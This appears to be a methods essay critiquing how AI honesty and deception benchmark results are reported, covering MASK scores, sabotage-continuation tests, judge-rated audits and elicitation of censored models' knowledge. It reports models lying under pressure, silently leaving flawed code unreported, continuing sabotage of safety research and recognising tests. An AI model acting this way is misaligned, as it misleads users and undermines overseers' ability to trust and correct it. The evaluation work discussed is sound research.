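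That order depends on counting only one answer per question. If an auditor draws four answers with an honesty prompt, the chance that at least one is honest is about the same as for a single answer from the best intervention. The prompt takes less effort, and it may be as good for an auditor who can verify a confession once it appears.

The error bars on the average combine the standard errors of the five settings, so they show how precisely the study measured those settings, but not how much the average would differ if the researchers had chosen five other settings.

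### Orders and gaps on MASK

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It concludes from these figures that Mythos Preview regained honesty that the other two models had lost. The table compares the two gaps on three scales.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Upper gap | Lower gap | Ratio |
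|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 95.4 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Log-odds | 3.03 | 2.23 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 6.2 |
| New numbers, same order | 92 | 90 | 80 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

MASK scores support the claim that Mythos Preview is more honest than Opus 4.6, if "more honest" means higher in whatever MASK ranks. Because the scores don't determine the sizes of the gaps between models, they don't show that Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is four times Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6. The weaker claim that the first lead is larger than the second is fairly robust, with a break-even k of 4.3.

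Sampling error could account for one of the orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, gives a sample of 904 MASK examples. If the earlier scores came from samples of similar size, the 5.1-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points and is unlikely to be chance. The 1.2-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points, so the claim "Opus 4.6 is more honest than Sonnet 4.6" is meaningful but poorly supported.

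If we read the results as frequencies, Opus 4.6 contradicted its beliefs 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview (9.7% of the examples against 4.6%). The ratio of their honesty scores is only 1.06.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 lied slightly more often on MASK than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in the comparison. Ranking the models this way requires only an order, which suits the data. But at scores near 95%, a difference of less than about 2 points between two models could easily be chance, so readers need the exact scores and their margins of error to judge "slightly." They also need to know why the sample has 904 examples when MASK has 1,000 public ones, because leaving out some examples, such as those on which a model has no belief, could change the order.

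News headlines often omit the name of the test, as in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), where the 92% appears to be a MASK score. MASK credits evasions as well as honest answers, and its prompts are written to provoke lies. A reader of the headline would probably think instead that the model answers honestly 92% of the time. A safer headline would be "Claude Opus 4.7 avoided contradicting its beliefs on 92% of a benchmark's pressure prompts".

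Models may also rank differently on other honesty tests than they do on MASK. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 on MASK and on science and mathematics problems where the user suggests a wrong answer. Opus 4.8 did better on questions that presuppose a false fact and on requests to use a tool that isn't available. Neither model did better on every test, so these results don't support calling either one more honest overall.

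Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 on all four of these tests, but the result of the unavailable-tool test is weak evidence. Anthropic built that test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had made something up, and warns that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse relative to other models. The other three results still support ranking Opus 4.8 higher.

Changing a test can also make scores from different system cards incomparable. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview scored 80.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% on a false-premise test that Anthropic had redesigned to be harder. Those two scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores from older cards.

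### Fewer failures and rare failures

besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.8 Hits Two 0% Honesty Scores in Just 41 Days* reports that Opus 4.8 was roughly four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to produce defective code without mentioning the defects, and attributes the result to Anthropic's system card. In the card's summary, Anthropic claims a "much lower tendency than any previous model" to leave flawed code unreported.

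The fourfold fall is a ratio of two frequencies, so it can be meaningful and true for this test, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is "four times as honest". For example, if Opus 4.7 failed silently in 20% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 5%, the share of cases without a silent failure would rise only from 80% to 95%.

besthub.dev also reports that a "lie rate" fell from 40% for Opus 4.5 and 25% for Opus 4.7 to 0% for Opus 4.8. It defines this as the chance that a model makes up an answer when its input data is flawed. The card contains a similar test, in which the model has to notice a flaw in the data or the code and correct it before reporting a result. A model that overlooks the flaw has made a mistake, but it hasn't contradicted a belief. Anthropic acknowledges that a lack of ability explained such failures in early Claude models, but argues that newer ones increasingly notice the problem and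 don't mention it.

A failure rate of 0% can't be the base of a ratio, and its precision depends on the number of cases. With no failures in 40 cases, the true rate could still be about 7%. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview always admitted to being an AI when a user asked, while Opus 4.8 did so in 97% of cases. The same limits apply to Mythos Preview's 0% failure rate there. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all caught every flaw in a later version of the flawed-data test, so they tie on that version, but a harder test might separate them.

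Counts are especially useful when failures are rare. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models the start of a task in which an AI was already undermining safety research, and measured how often they continued undermining it. Anthropic reproduces the results as 0.1% for Opus 5, 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5. The institute also gives the count for Opus 5, which is 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.135%. That is about one sixth of the rate for Opus 4.8, whereas the rounded 0.1% would make it one eighth.

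With only two cases, the ratio is very uncertain. If we treat the samples as independent, a 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.49%, so Mythos 5's rate could be anywhere from about 28 to more than 800 times as high. We can be confident that Opus 5 did this less often than Mythos 5, but not that it did so 100 times less often.

The same tests also measured something closer to honesty, which is how often a model's output conflicted with its own reasoning. This happened in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. Because these figures are frequencies, it is meaningful to say that Opus 5 did this about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. That comparison may not hold in ordinary use, because all the models could tell these tests from real tasks when the institute asked them to.

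### Judge ratings and wrong answers

For Opus 5's behavioral audit, another AI model ran about 3,200 investigations of each model, and Mythos 5 rated the transcripts on several dozen traits, including deception of users. Anthropic concludes from the average ratings that Opus 5 misleads users at rates similar to or lower than those of three other Claude models, with "large gains" on deception and important omissions.

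These averages mix how often a model deceives with how serious each case is, so they are not rates. In this invented example, a judge scores deception from 1 (none) to 10.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 10 | Average | Average if 10 becomes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| Model Q | 70% | 30% | 0% | 1.30 | 1.30 |

P has the lower average, although it is seriously deceptive in 2% of transcripts and Q never is. Changing only the number assigned to the top rating reverses their order. To show that Opus 5 is less deceptive under every numbering that keeps the ratings in order, Anthropic would have to publish the share of transcripts at each rating so that readers could check for stochastic dominance.

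A claim of "large gains" needs even more support, because it depends on the size of the differences. Anthropic rates every transcript on every trait, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a rating for political propaganda. Adding more transcripts where deception never comes up would pull every model's average toward the bottom of the scale and shrink the gaps, even if the models hadn't changed. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models, which is sensible for ranking models but doesn't justify calling a gain "large".

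A judge model may also rate its own developer's models too leniently. Anthropic tested for this in the Opus 4.8 card by telling Claude models that a transcript came either from Claude or from another AI. Opus 4.7 gave ratings up to 0.4 points higher on a 10-point scale when told the author was Claude, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. Such leniency probably matters little when comparing Claude models with each other, but it could decide a close comparison with another company's model.

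Opus 5's results on factual questions show why it helps to report each outcome separately. On AA-Omniscience, a test that models answer from memory, Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its rate of wrong answers, or hallucinations, was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 also declined to answer 17 points less often. It is meaningful to say that Opus 5 was more accurate but also wrong more often, because both comparisons depend only on the order of the scores.

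The net score combines them by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. Opus 5 scored 0.49, which on this reading puts it about 0.05 ahead of Opus 4.8. But this gives a wrong answer exactly as much weight as a correct one. If a wrong answer costs w times as much as a correct answer is worth, Opus 5's lead in points is

11 − 6w,

which becomes negative when w exceeds 1.83. A user who considers one wrong answer as bad as two correct answers are good should therefore prefer Opus 4.8 on this test.

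Neither number measures how often a model lies, because some wrong answers are honest mistakes. A guess that the model presents as knowledge is closer to dishonesty, and Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure about. The AA-Omniscience results don't separate these guesses from honest mistakes.

### Several methods on one model

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each, and had Gemini 3 Flash rate each answer's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100. They used the average rating as the honesty score. The table gives some of their results,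 and its last three columns are percentages of responses.

| Method | Score, Qwen3-32B | Score, Qwen3-VL-8B | With lies, 32B | With lies, 8B | Refusals, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 | 36.6 | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| Honesty system prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 | 32.9 | 37.0 | 0.9 |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 13.1 |
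| Plain text continuation | 62.9 | 34.8 | 16.9 | 29.4 | 5.1 |
| Continuing the user's message | 37.9 | 15.5 | 40.6 | 14.9 | 0.2 |

Truthful examples scored higher than fine-tuning on the 32B model but lower on the 8B model. Both comparisons are between methods on the same model, so they hold under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order. Because each score is an average of ratings, renumbering the ratings could in principle reverse these results. But the other measures agree with them. On each model, the method with the higher score also produced fewer responses with lies and mentioned more of the true facts (72% against 55% on the 32B model, and 52% against 34% on the 8B model).

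The claim "Fine-tuning helped the smaller model more" is not meaningful if the scores only give an order. The smaller model gained 23.0 points, from 17.2 to 40.2, and the larger gained 9.2, from 42.8 to 52.0, so the gains cover separate parts of the scale. Making each point above 42.8 count three times as much would keep the scores in the same order but raise the larger model's gain to 27.6, which reverses the claim.

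A comparison between two larger models is better supported. Plain text continuation, which presents the question as part of a document instead of a chat, raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15.3 to 82.6 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 75.6. Both Qwen3.5-397B scores lie between the two DeepSeek-R1 scores, so DeepSeek-R1 gained more under every monotone rescaling. The same is true of the share of true facts mentioned, which rose from 14.8% to 61.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 25.4% to 52.6% for Qwen3.5-397B.

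The claim "DeepSeek-R1 became 5.4 times as honest" isn't meaningful, because scores that only give an order don't support ratios. The starting score also depended on the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely, and they note that choosing questions it always refused would have made the starting scores much worse.

Counting lies instead of rating answers can move a method from worst to best. On the 8B model, continuing the user's message gave the lowest honesty score but also the smallest share of responses with lies. Its responses were very short and almost never contained any facts. On the same model, the honesty prompt reduced lies but doubled refusals. Someone who wants information would rank these methods differently from someone who only wants to avoid falsehoods.

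It is also unclear how much of the improvement reflects honesty itself. Examples of ordinary chat, unrelated to truthfulness, also raised honesty scores noticeably, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by making it harder for a model to withhold information, without making it more inclined to be honest. It is therefore safer to say that the methods raised the accuracy and completeness of answers on censored topics than to say that they made the model more honest.

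### Verdicts and rewordings

Some claims in the table are shortened to the form a reader or journalist might repeat. The verdict covers only whether the type of scale supports the claim, and the next column lists weaknesses that would remain on any scale.

| Claim | Reading it needs | Verdict | Other weak point | Strongest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning made Claude models 2.4 times as honest | Ratio scale of the trait | Fails | Includes the prompt's effect; one setting starts at 0% by construction | Fine-tuning and a prompt raised the average honesty rate in five settings from 27% to 65% |
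| Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by four times as much as Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 | Interval scale | Fails | Sampling error: the lower gap may be chance | Mythos Preview scored higher on MASK than both |
| Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate | Frequency in general use | Fails as worded | The prompts put pressure on the model to lie | It avoided contradicting its beliefs on 92% of MASK prompts |
| Opus 4.8 is four times as honest about code | Ratio scale of the trait | Fails | Silence may reflect ability | It left flawed code unreported about a quarter as often on one test |
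| Opus 5 continued sabotage 100 times less often than Mythos 5 | Frequency | Holds for this test | Sampling error: only two cases | It did so much less often, in 2 of 1,482 samples |
| Opus 5 made large gains on deceiving users | Interval scale of ratings | Fails | Depends on the mix of scenarios | Its average deception rating was lower than earlier models' in this audit |
| Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates more | Order of two frequencies | Holds | Wrong answers aren't necessarily lies | No change needed |
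| Fine-tuning helped the smaller Qwen3 model more | Interval scale | Fails | Only 90 questions | Fine-tuning beat truthful examples on the smaller model and lost to them on the larger |

### What a report should publish

Readers could check most claims like these themselves if developers published the following:

- The number of examples with each outcome. For MASK, this means honest answers, lies, evasions and examples with no belief. Readers can then choose their own value for an evasion, calculate the margin of error and see whether a ratio rests on two cases or two hundred.
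- The starting and final score for every gain, in percentage points. "11% higher" can mean two things, and a gain of 10 points can't be compared with another until readers know where both began.
- Results for each model and each test. An average over five settings or a family of models hides whether one side leads everywhere.
- Results for each random seed, if the claim is about a training method. Three separate scores show whether one method's runs dominate another's, which an average and an error bar do not.
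- The share of transcripts at each rating, if a judge rates them.
- The version of the test, the judge, and the reason for leaving out any examples. If any of these has changed since the last report, the developer should also rerun an older model.
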